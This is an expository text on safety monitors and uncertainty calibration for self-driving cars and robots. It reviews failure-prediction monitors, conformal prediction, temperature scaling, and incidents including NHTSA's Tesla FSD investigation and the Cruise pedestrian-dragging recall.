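On ordinary photographs, tests for unfamiliar input were barely better than guessing at identifying a detector's failures. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) used three such tests to pick out the photographs in which a detector had missed a person. The AUROC, here the chance that a failure gets a higher alarm score than a success, was between 52.5% and 54.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

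### Predicting missed people

Zimmermann and colleagues built their own monitor, Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), to predict misses directly. It compares two descriptions of the same image.

1. The detector, YOLOv8, processes the image, and the monitor reads its internal activity at three scales, for small, medium and large objects.
2. DINO, a general-purpose image network that learned from unlabelled pictures, produces a separate description of the image.
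3. Small trained networks turn each description into a list of 64 numbers.
4. The monitor treats the two lists as directions in space and measures the angle between them. It accepts the image if the angle is small and rejects it if the angle is large.

During training, an image counted as unsafe if the detector missed even one person in it. The training made the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones, and the final cut-off is about 32 degrees. Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so the monitor would almost always reject an image that produced random lists. This is a sensible default, but a strange image won't necessarily produce them.

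The researchers tested KGFP on 2,693 ordinary photographs containing 10,777 people, and on six sets of unusual images. The table gives the percentage of people in each monitor's accepted images that the detector found. ViM, another test for unfamiliar input, looks for internal activity that doesn't fit the main patterns in the training data.

| Images | No monitor | KGFP | Nearest neighbour | ViM |
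|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3 | 84.5 | 65.1 | 65.5 |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 67.3 |
| Handmade objects | 31.5 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Paintings | 29.7 | 36.2 | 32.8 | 32.3 |
| Sketches | 24.9 | 29.5 | 32.7 | 34.1 |
| Cartoons | 13.2 | 19.3 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Tattoos | 9.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Average of the six unusual sets | 29.1 | 34.2 | 32.8 | 32.4 |

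On ordinary photographs, KGFP is far better than the tests for unfamiliar input. On the unusual sets, its average lead over the nearest-neighbour test is only 1.4 points, and it does worse than that test on sketches and handmade objects. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity does go along with failure in such extreme styles. Their conclusion reports 85% for both familiar and novel images, but their results show 34.2% for the novel ones. On the weather set, which is the most relevant to driving, KGFP reduced the share of missed people from 34% to 29%.

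The comparison also favours KGFP because it was trained on labelled failures, unlike the tests for unfamiliar input. A monitor trained on the same labels but given only DINO's description reached 69.1% on ordinary photographs. An ordinary classifier given both descriptions reached 83.7%, so the angle adds less than a percentage point. Most of the gain comes from combining the two descriptions and training on failures.

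### How many images does the monitor reject?

These results are for a false-positive rate of 5%. The researchers set each monitor's cut-off on held-out ordinary photographs so that it rejected 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The total share of rejected images is higher because the monitor also rejects images in which the detector missed someone, as intended.

Zimmermann and colleagues do not report that total, but their figures imply a minimum number of people in the rejected images. The detector found 64.3% of the 10,777 people, or about 6,930. Suppose all of these were in accepted images, where the detector found 84.5% of the people. The accepted images would then contain about 8,200 people, so at least 24% of all the people must be in rejected images. The share is higher if the detector also found people in the rejected images. If it found 40% of the people there,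 those images would contain about 45% of everyone in the test.

KGFP identifies images the car should not rely on, but it doesn't find the people the detector missed. When it flags an image, the car needs to use another source of information or respond cautiously.

The researchers kept the same cut-off for the unusual images, as a car would have to in unexpected conditions. But the false-positive rate on those images may no longer be 5%, and a monitor that rejects more images can look better just because it is stricter. The AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. On the unusual images, it was 80.3% for KGFP and 68.9% for the nearest-neighbour test, so KGFP still ranked the images better than the table suggests. But its cut-off no longer worked well, since the detector missed about two thirds of the people in the images that KGFP accepted.

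A car would also have to run DINO alongside the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues expect this to cause a significant delay but did not measure it, and they suggest checking only some of the images in a video.

### Monitors for lidar and driving cameras

Yatbaz and colleagues built TRIM, a monitor for a lidar detector, and tested it on recordings from nuScenes. A frame (one lidar scan) counts as a failure if the detector misses at least one road user up to 50 m ahead and within 5.5 m to either side. The detector failed on 918 of the 6,019 test frames, or about 15%.

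Perception often gets worse gradually, for example as a parked van hides more and more of a cyclist. TRIM therefore uses four frames covering 1.5 seconds, whereas earlier lidar monitors processed each frame separately. It summarises the detector's internal activity in each frame with a few statistics, such as averages and maximums, and a small network computes an alarm score from the sequence of statistics.

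Using earlier frames helped only a little, raising the AUROC from 68.6% for a single-frame version to 70.4% for TRIM. To catch 95% of the failures, the single-frame version raised false alarms on 81.8% of good frames and TRIM on 75.9%. When TRIM had to catch only half the failures, its false alarm rate fell to 24%. The monitoring network itself runs in well under a millisecond, so computing time is not what limits its use.

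Using the detector's highest confidence score as a monitor was worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 43.6%. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because crowded scenes contain both more objects to miss and more objects that the detector is sure about. In such scenes, the detector can be highly confident about a car and still miss a pedestrian.

For cameras, *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) trained a monitor on activity from four layers of a detector instead of only the last one. Early layers respond to fine detail and later ones to whole objects, and the monitor learns how much weight to give each layer. *LFA* tested the monitor on KITTI and BDD100K with the detectors Faster R-CNN and DETR. A frame again counted as a failure if the detector missed any labelled object. The table gives the AUROC.

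| Detector and dataset | Monitor using confidence scores | Monitor using the last layer | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 85.4% | 89.1% | 91.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 73.5% | 79.3% | 84.2% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 79.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 70.1% | 69.7% | 71.6% |

LFA had the best ranking in all four tests, but its lead was small on the more varied BDD100K. A better ranking also doesn't guarantee fewer missed failures. With DETR on KITTI, LFA missed 21% of the failures at its chosen cut-off, while the last-layer monitor missed 6%. Judging by the published scores, LFA raised fewer false alarms there, so a lower cut-off would probably have caught more failures. With DETR on BDD100K, LFA missed 13% and the last-layer monitor 33%.

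The studies used different detectors, data and definitions of failure, so these AUROC figures don't show that camera monitors are better than lidar monitors. In both studies, a frame counts as a failure whether the missed object is a child stepping off the kerb or a distant parked car.

### When failures are rare, most alarms are false

At the setting that catches 95% of failures, TRIM would raise about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones on its test frames, so about 82% of its alarms would be false. Random alarms would be false 85% of the time, which means an alarm from TRIM at this setting carries very little information.

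Even a much better monitor would have this problem if failures were rarer. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of good frames. The table shows what happens over 100,000 frames.

| Share of frames with a failure | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14,250 | 4,250 | 23% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 98% |

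The monitor is equally good in every row. In the last row, it raises more false alarms than correct ones because there are 999 good frames for every failure. At two frames a second, the rate at which nuScenes is labelled, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds, while a real failure would occur about every eight minutes. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about 0.1% of good frames, a fiftieth of the assumed rate.

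Alarms can be worth acting on even when 98% of them are false. But the 2% that are correct can't be compared directly with the 1% chance of hitting a person that justified a stop in the earlier braking example, because a correct alarm means only that the detector missed some object, which usually won't be a person in the car's path. A car that braked every ten seconds would also endanger the traffic behind it. A milder response, such as driving a little slower, does less harm when the alarm is false, so the car could use it more often. Yatbaz and colleagues likewise recommend TRIM as one signal among several, not as an alarm on its own.

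### Does a monitor need the network's internal activity?

KGFP, TRIM and LFA all read the detector's internal activity. This assumes that the activity contains signs of failure that don't show in the output. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, September 2026) tested this assumption on two other driving tasks.

The first was mapping the lanes around the car, using a network called LaneSegNet. A frame counted as a failure if the lanes were off by more than 0.5 m on average. The second was planning the car's path for the next three seconds, using a network called VAD. Under the main definition, a planned path was a failure if it was more than 2 m from the human driver's on average.

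For each task, the researchers trained one monitor on the network's internal activity, another on information available outside the network, and a third on both. For the lane maps, the outside information was the predicted map, including its confidence scores, the smoothness of its lanes and whether any lanes were duplicates. For planning, it was the planned path, the car's own motion and the navigation command (such as "turn left"). The table gives the monitors' AUROC.

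| Failure | Internal activity | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes off by more than 0.5 m | 78.0% | 82.5% | 81.1% |
| Path more than 2 m from the human driver's | 86.8% | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| Path touches the road's edge when the human driver's did not | 78.0% | 81.8% | 80.2% |

Outside information predicted failures better than internal activity did, and adding internal activity to it brought no measurable gain. For the lane maps, the difference between the last two columns could be anything from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 0.8. Internal activity still predicted failures well on its own, so a study that tested only the first column would have looked like a success.

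The second row is slightly circular, because the outside information includes the path whose error the monitor has to predict. Advani and colleagues therefore added tests such as the one in the third row, which depends on the location of the road's edge, a detail missing from the outside information. They got the same result. For paths that came within 1 m of another road user, the two monitors performed almost equally, at 70.5% with internal activity and 70.3% without, and neither did very well.

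The audit also found misleadingly high AUROCs on one test, in which monitors had to predict whether the planned path would end up pointing more than 10 degrees away from the human driver's. The navigation command alone predicted this with an AUROC of 79.5%, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance. A monitor that scores well on this test is therefore mostly detecting that the car is turning, which the navigation command already indicates.

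Tests for unfamiliar input were useful for the lane maps, with an AUROC of up to 72.9%. For a planning failure that also included collisions, their AUROC was 50.0% (chance level) with camera features and 52.6% with features from the network's overhead view of the scene. This agrees with the results for missed people in ordinary photographs.

The audit covers two networks, and neither is an object detector. An object detector that misses a pedestrian leaves nothing in its output for a monitor to examine, unlike a network that draws a lane badly. Internal activity could therefore be more useful for missed objects, but the studies of object detectors haven't shown this convincingly. TRIM's confidence baseline used a single number per frame, although the count, size and position of the boxes might have given much more information about the scene. KGFP has no comparison with an output-only monitor.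 With DETR on BDD100K, a monitor that used only confidence scores came within 0.7 points of LFA.

### Tesla's visibility warnings

A US investigation centres on a monitor already in use on public roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies only on cameras. Since Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, its cars have had a "degradation detection system" that is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

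The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. It published its first findings in March 2026 in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

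NHTSA (2026) then began an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. It has not concluded that the cars are defective. In a letter to Tesla that July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA still called the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver an "alleged defect". It's also unclear whether an earlier warning would have prevented the crashes, since a driver would still have had to react.

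Tesla started work on an update to the system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, and would apparently have made no difference in the other six. When NHTSA published its findings, it didn't know which cars had the update.

Nine crashes are weak evidence of how often the monitor fails. The true number may be higher, because NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. The public documents also don't show how many of the system's warnings came in time or how many were false. In the July letter, NHTSA asks for these counts and the cut-off that triggers a warning. The answers would allow a base-rate calculation like the one above, but with real figures.

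Some of NHTSA's other questions concern the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. The agency asks what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers can also overlook it more easily when there is a real failure. It is not known whether Tesla had this trade-off in mind.

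NHTSA has also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras. A car with radar can compare the radar data with the camera images and notice a vehicle that the cameras have lost in the glare. With cameras alone, the monitor has to judge from the images themselves whether they are reliable. This is a plausible reason for late warnings, but the investigation has not confirmed it.

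Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The company asked for more time on eight of the questions, including those about needless braking and driver alerts, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved that deadline to 23 September. No recall has followed so far.

### The Cruise crash

In an earlier case, the manufacturer acknowledged the fault. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the Cruise car stopped and then tried to pull over. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) and seriously injured her, according to techyes' *Cruise recall 950 driverless cars pedestrian crash injury* (2023).

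The car moved again because of its collision detection subsystem, which identifies the type of crash and decides how the car should respond. Cruise stated in the recall notice that its system "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision", meaning a side impact. The company recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that the car stays where it is after such a crash. According to NHTSA, the fault could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

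The system detected that something had gone wrong but misdiagnosed it, which is a different failure of self-assessment from the kind KGFP or TRIM is meant to detect. Pulling over is normally cautious, since a car that has been in a collision is usually safer at the roadside than in a traffic lane, but here it was dangerous because the diagnosis was wrong. The monitors described above provide even less of a diagnosis, since they flag a whole frame without locating the missed object. A car that reacts to such an alarm by changing lanes or pulling over could steer into the person its detector missed. Slowing down in its lane depends less on knowing where that person is.

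## Can miscalibrated uncertainty be corrected, and is correction enough?

A monitor leaves a model's uncertainty estimates as they are and adds a warning. Engineers can also correct the estimates, using the model's errors on held-out data. Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence this way, and conformal prediction puts a margin around a predicted quantity. Both methods take little compute and work well as long as conditions stay the same.

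### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores by a single number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. If *z* is the list of raw scores, the corrected confidence is

the largest value in softmax(*z*/*T*).

Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.84. Dividing them by a temperature of *T* = 2 gives 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls to 0.63. A temperature below 1 raises confidence instead. Engineers pick the *T* that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. The highest score stays the highest, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change.

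Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.53% to 1.26% on the 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues found badly overconfident. The method divides the network's raw scores by a single number, *T*. This is effective because the overconfidence comes largely from training that inflates those scores, and the division shrinks them again.

More flexible corrections can do worse. Matrix scaling recomputes each class's score from all the classes' scores, so 100 classes require fitting about 10,000 numbers. Fitted on 5,000 held-out images, it raised the same network's ECE to 25.49%.

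### Split conformal prediction

A planner often needs an estimate of how far off a prediction could be. Split conformal prediction provides this as a margin. Here is how it works for a model that predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds.

1. Run the trained model on 99 held-out cases and record each error, the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
2. Choose a target error rate, such as 10%.
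3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 0.8 m.
4. Draw a circle with a radius of 0.8 m around every new prediction.

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) give the general rule for setting the margin. With *N* held-out errors and a target error rate α, the margin is the *k*-th smallest error, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

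If the new case is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 errors are sorted by size. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10%. The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate, since a bad model gets a wide margin.

"No different in kind" here means that the 100 cases are exchangeable, that is, every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Independent cases from the same source meet this condition.

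### What the 90% covers

The guarantee is that a new case falls inside the margin with probability at least 90%, averaged over possible held-out sets and new cases. An engineer has only one held-out set, and if it contains 99 errors, the true coverage of the resulting margin will usually be between 83% and 95%.

A larger margin can give more assurance. For 95% confidence that the margin covers at least 90% of new cases, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' formula sets it at the 939th smallest of 1,000 held-out errors instead of the 901st. With only 99 held-out cases, the formula gives no usable margin.

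The average can also hide low coverage in dangerous conditions. If 90% of pedestrians cross by day and the margin covers 95% of them, it can cover as few as 45% of those who cross at night and still reach 90% overall. Engineers can compute a separate margin for night, but they have to identify the group in advance and collect enough cases from it. No finite data set can supply a useful margin for every combination of darkness, rain, clothing and speed.

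Small error targets also require a lot of data. A 10% target requires at least 9 held-out errors, a 1% target 99, and a 0.1% target 999. With exactly that many, the margin is the largest error in the set.

### When conditions change

Both methods assume that future cases will resemble the held-out ones. If fog doubles every position error, the 0.8 m margin covers only those pedestrians whose error in clear weather would have been below 0.4 m. A temperature of 2 still turns a confidence of 0.84 into 0.63, even if such predictions are now right only 40% of the time.

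According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), researchers long tested new calibration methods mostly on data from the same source as the held-out data. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) made the problem widely known in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a large comparison of methods under distribution shift. Recalibration worked on familiar data, but *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarises the result by saying that it "falls short" under shift. Ensembles held up better.

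Recalibrating recent image models can make their calibration worse under strong distribution shift. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of ConvNeXt, an underconfident newer model, from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary photographs. Temperature scaling corrects underconfidence by raising confidence. Distribution shift also raises confidence relative to accuracy, so under a strong shift the two effects add up. For EVA, another newer model, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five levels of image corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. The other recalibration methods they tried also left EVA worse calibrated at those levels than no correction did.

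For two older models, a ResNet and a vision transformer, recalibration still helped on new sets of real photographs, though less on the harder set. But an engineer can't assume that recalibration will do no harm, because its effect depends on whether the model was originally overconfident or underconfident.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite pictures with simulated cloud and other disturbances. Temperature scaling could not make up for the resulting loss of calibration. In the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the networks' confidence stayed so high that a rule for rejecting doubtful predictions accepted nearly all of them.

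Ensembles did not solve the problem either, which seems to conflict with the 2019 result. One possible reason is that Lehmann and colleagues kept each image network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it. All members of such an ensemble receive the same distorted description of a cloudy image, so their predictions differ little. A Gaussian process on top of the network roughly halved the ECE in heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

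### Other ways to handle a shift

Engineers who know what the new conditions will be can reweight the held-out data. If 10% of the held-out cases are rainy but half of all future drives will be, each rainy case should get a weight of 5 and each dry case a weight of about 0.56. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work. Cases that look the same must have the same chance of each outcome before and after the shift, and the held-out data must include every kind of case that will occur. For example, reweighting can't correct for snow if the held-out data has no snowy cases.

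Collecting a few labelled examples in the new conditions is more reliable when possible. Feng and colleagues needed only 1% of a second driving dataset to recalibrate their lidar detector for it. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) instead adapts a safety predictor to new images without labels, and reports far fewer false positives under shift on simulated and small physical cars. Without labels, though, we can't directly check whether the adapted probabilities are right.

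A designer can also try to improve the estimates before recalibrating them. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) changes how a network is trained. It reports a lower ECE than most rival methods at every level of image corruption. Ataei and Dhiman (2024), in *DADEE*, combine estimates from an ensemble with estimates from a network trained on another network's errors, for a robot that must avoid obstacles. The table gives their calibration errors in a simple curve-fitting test.

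| Estimate | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on errors | 0.067 | 0.238 |
| Ensemble | 0.491 | 0.196 |
| Both combined | 0.066 | 0.080 |

The error-trained network can only learn about errors where it has data. The ensemble's disagreement is a better guide elsewhere, but it measures ordinary noise poorly. Combining the two also gave the lowest failure rate in a simulated navigation task. The result is promising, but a test on a curve with one input is weak evidence of how the method would perform on camera images.

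### When the agent causes the shift

The weather changes regardless of what the car does, but a learning agent also changes its own data, because a new policy leads to new states and new reactions from people nearby. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift. Suppose an engineer computes a safety margin from how pedestrians behave around a cautious car. The margin is small, so the car drives closer to people, who then behave differently from the pedestrians in the data.

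Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated this with a car and a pedestrian who moves away as the car approaches. When they computed the margin once and kept it, coverage fell from the intended 90% to nearly zero. When they recomputed it after each change of plan, coverage was still close to zero in the early rounds, because each new margin described the pedestrian's reaction to the previous plan. Coverage recovered once the plan stopped changing much. The pedestrian left the predicted area by moving away from the car, so the low coverage doesn't mean that the car nearly always hit the pedestrian. The same failure would be more dangerous with a pedestrian who steps forward to make the car stop.

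Their remedy adds an allowance for the next change of plan:

next margin = measured margin + sensitivity × size of the change in plan,

where the sensitivity limits how strongly others can react. In a second simulation, with drones, the search started from a deliberately large margin of 8 m. The first measurement gave 1.31 m, but the method reduced the margin only to 3.82 m, and over later rounds to about 1 m. It kept its promised coverage in both simulations. The drone test was an easy one for safety, since the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and even the uncorrected methods had none.

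The sensitivity is the guarantee's weak point. Like SafeOpt's slope limit, it bounds something unknown, in this case human behaviour, and the guarantee fails if that bound is too low.

Staying close to recorded behaviour avoids some of the difficulty. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) compared several ways to change a robot's policy after a safety alert. The method that steered the robot back to earlier safe paths came close to the target error rate. The others did not reduce errors much under a stricter target, probably because they took the robot into states that the data did not cover.

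### Choosing a policy without invalidating its guarantee

Choosing between policies can invalidate a guarantee even when nobody reacts to the agent. An engineer who estimates the risk of many policies and deploys the most ambitious one that looks safe is more likely to pick a policy whose risk was underestimated by chance, which is the statistical counterpart of model exploitation.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice in the guarantee. The method deploys a mixture of a policy already known to be safe and a new one that earns more reward. The agent can compute how often each policy takes each action, so it can reweight its old data to estimate the risk of any mixture.

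Say a robot has made 1,000 trips with its safe policy. It fell on 5 of 50 fast trips and on 19 of 950 slow ones, an overall fall rate of 2.4%. The new policy would walk fast 80% of the time, for an estimated rate of 8.4%. A mixture of the two policies that walks fast 20% of the time has an estimated rate of 3.6%, which is acceptable if the limit is 4%. The method starts near the safe policy and moves towards the new one until the estimate, plus an allowance for the unknown next trip, reaches the limit.

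In a test that imitates the design of biological molecules, this control kept the rate of unusable proposals near the chosen limit, compared with over 80% without it. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the search wasted fewer trials.

Prinster and colleagues point out that their guarantee is an average over situations, so it gives little assurance that a particular action is safe in a particular place. It also assumes that the situations themselves do not change. The exact weights are too slow to compute, so the experiments used approximations. The theorem also adds a term to the limit, and this term grows if replacing a single old observation can substantially change the chosen mixture.

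### Adjusting the margin after each error

Online conformal methods make no assumption about what future cases will be like. They watch for errors and adjust the margin as they go, an approach that goes back to Gibbs and Candès (2021). In a simple version with a 10% error target, the margin

- widens by 0.09 m whenever the true position falls outside it, and
- narrows by 0.01 m whenever the true position falls inside it.

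Nine successes shrink the margin as much as one error widens it, so the margin is stable only when about one case in ten is an error. If errors become more frequent, the margin grows until they are rare enough again. As long as the errors have some maximum size, the long-run error rate approaches 10% however the conditions change, even if the agent causes the change.

However, the protection comes late. If fog raises the margin the car needs from 0.8 m to 1.7 m, the car will make at least ten errors before its margin is wide enough. Steps five times as large would reduce this to two errors, but the margin would also jump by almost half a metre after every error in clear weather.

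A long-run error rate also doesn't determine when the errors happen. They could all come in the first minutes of every fog bank. A system could even reach exactly 10% by using a huge margin nine times out of ten and no margin the tenth time, much as the forecaster who always says 30% is calibrated but unhelpful.

The method also needs feedback on its errors. This is easy to get for a predicted path, since the car's sensors show two seconds later where the pedestrian went. But if the detector never reports the pedestrian, the method records no error and the margin keeps shrinking.

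### Safe optimisation with a budget of violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) applies the idea to SafeOpt. Its method, SAFE-BOCP, does not need the limit on the norm that SafeOpt's users can rarely supply. In exchange, the user has to accept that a chosen share of trials may be unsafe.

SAFE-BOCP sets β, the multiplier for the width of the confidence band, from a running total that rises after each unsafe trial and falls after each safe one. With 50 trials, an accepted rate of unsafe trials of 30%, the update rate from one of the paper's experiments and a starting total of zero, the total rises by 1.45 after an unsafe trial and falls by 0.55 after a safe one. A search could begin like this:

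| Trial | Total before the trial | β | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | unsafe |
| 2 | 1.45 | infinite | safe |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.64 | safe |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.45 | safe |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0 | not yet known |

When the total reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the search may use only the settings the user knew to be safe at the start. This fallback makes the guarantee possible because it always stops a run of errors. If the measurements show exactly whether each trial was safe, the share of unsafe trials at the end cannot exceed the limit, whatever the function looks like. With noisy measurements, the algorithm also counts near misses as unsafe, and the guarantee holds with a probability the user chooses. This version requires a known bound on how often large measurement errors occur.

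Less reassuringly, the table also shows that β is back at 0 after three safe trials, so the search may then try any setting whose average estimate is safe, with no margin for uncertainty. The algorithm uses the accepted rate as an allowance, so a run of safe trials lets it take more risk. A user can make the search more cautious at first by starting the total just below 1, but its later caution still depends on recent errors.

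Zhang and colleagues compared the two algorithms using a kernel whose length scale was three times too long, so both modeled the function as much smoother than it was. For much of the search, more than 30% of SafeOpt's trials so far had been unsafe, although it is meant to have none. SAFE-BOCP kept unsafe trials within its 30% limit and found a setting with 97.5% of the best possible value, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt.

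When SafeOpt had the right kernel and a sufficient norm limit, however, it made no unsafe trials and reached about 83% of the best value in 20 trials. SAFE-BOCP, which was allowed a 10% violation rate, reached 84.5%. Accepting violations gained very little in this case, so SAFE-BOCP is mainly useful when nobody can justify SafeOpt's assumptions.

### When is a violation rate acceptable?

In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an algorithm recommends films, and a recommendation counts as unsafe if the viewer rates the film below 4 out of 5. A 10% failure rate is tolerable there. It may also be tolerable for a small robot that falls onto a mat, if each fall delays the experiment by only a minute. For the spinal stimulation that SafeOpt's designers had in mind, that rate would mean that one trial in ten could hurt the patient and set back recovery.

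The limit applies to individual trials, so it is looser than it may sound. A 10% limit allows two unsafe trials in every search of 20. By comparison, SafeOpt with β fixed at 2, which has no guarantee, made an unsafe trial in only about 4% of its searches in Fiedler and colleagues' tests, though the figure rose to 29% on the worst function. SAFE-BOCP guarantees its limit even on difficult functions, but it permits more violations on easy ones.

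The rate also counts a stumble and a fall down the stairs as one violation each. A user could set a separate threshold for severe harm, but the algorithm can learn about severe harm only by causing some. If a single violation is unacceptable, safety has to come from something known beforehand, such as a slope limit or a tested backup policy, rather than from a rule that adjusts after errors.

### Calibrated for which decision?

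Recalibration may not be enough even if it succeeds and conditions stay the same. Zhao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that the usual definition of calibration can be too weak for the decisions people base on the predictions. A detector might give the same probabilities for many similar objects on the road.

| | Plastic bag | Bird | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
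| Predicted | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Actual frequency | 90% | 5% | 5% |

Its confidence in its answer, "plastic bag", is perfectly calibrated, so the ECE is zero. But the planner's decision depends on the last column. Using the earlier penalties of 1 for a needless stop and 99 for hitting a person, the planner calculates an average penalty per object of about 0.5 for driving on and about 1 for braking, so it drives on. The true average for driving on is 4.95, about ten times what the planner calculated.

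A model is decision-calibrated if this cannot happen on average. For every decision rule and cost function in a chosen set,

average cost according to the predictions = average cost in reality.

The designer could instead require the full list of class probabilities to be right for every list the model can output. That would solve the problem for all decisions, but checking it can take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues show that the requirement becomes manageable if it covers only decisions with a limited number of possible actions, such as a planner's choice between braking and driving on.

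This is a better target than a low ECE when the designer knows what the predictions are for. But it is still an average over the data, so it has the same weakness as ECE under distribution shift and can hide errors in a small group.

### Predictions about several outcomes together

A second argument comes from *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021), which shows that many decisions require joint predictions. These give the probabilities of combinations of outcomes, which single predictions leave out. Suppose a delivery robot may cross a new floor up to ten times. It gains 1 for each trip without a slip and loses 12 for each slip. Two models both predict a 10% chance of slipping on any one trip. In the first, slips on different trips are independent. In the second, there is a 10% chance that the floor is oily, in which case the robot slips every time, and otherwise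 it never slips.

| | Separate luck | Oily or not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slip on one trip | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of at least one slip in ten trips | 65% | 10% |
| Best plan | stay off the floor | try once, continue if there is no slip |
| Expected gain from the best plan | 0 | 7.8 |

Both models can be perfectly calibrated for single trips, yet their best plans are opposite. Under the first model, every trip loses 0.3 on average and the robot learns nothing from a test. Under the second, a single test trip resolves the uncertainty. An agent that knows only the 10% figure can't tell whether exploring is worthwhile.

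The first model's uncertainty is aleatoric and the second's is epistemic, so joint predictions can measure this distinction through its effects. The same research group later tested common methods in *The Neural Testbed* (2022) and found that some made good single predictions but poor joint ones. Success in simple trial-and-error problems depended on the quality of the joint predictions. Temperature scaling cannot supply this joint information because it corrects each prediction separately.

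### When a wrong estimate is good enough

A reasonable reply to both arguments is that an agent can choose the right action with the wrong probabilities, as long as they put the actions in the right order. For example, if a robot's estimates of its risk of falling are all three times too low, they still rank its actions correctly by that risk. Malik and colleagues conceded this point about their own recalibration method, and the mixed results of later experiments are consistent with it.

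| Gait | Estimated risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | 3% |
| Medium | 2% | 6% |
| Fast | 4% | 12% |

A robot that wants the safest gait picks the slow one, as it should. Correcting the estimates would not change its choice.

But if its instructions are to walk as fast as possible with a risk below 5%, it picks the fast gait and falls more than twice as often as the limit allows. Risk estimates only need to rank actions correctly to show which is safer, but they must be accurate in size to keep an agent within a risk limit. They must also be accurate in size when an agent weighs a risk against another drawback, as a car does when it decides whether to brake. The ranking also has to be correct among the actions that look best, where an agent searching through thousands of plans is most likely to find its model's mistakes.

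A designer can sometimes avoid relying on a learned estimate for the right level of uncertainty. LoSBO, for example, enforces its safety limit with separate bounds on slope and noise.
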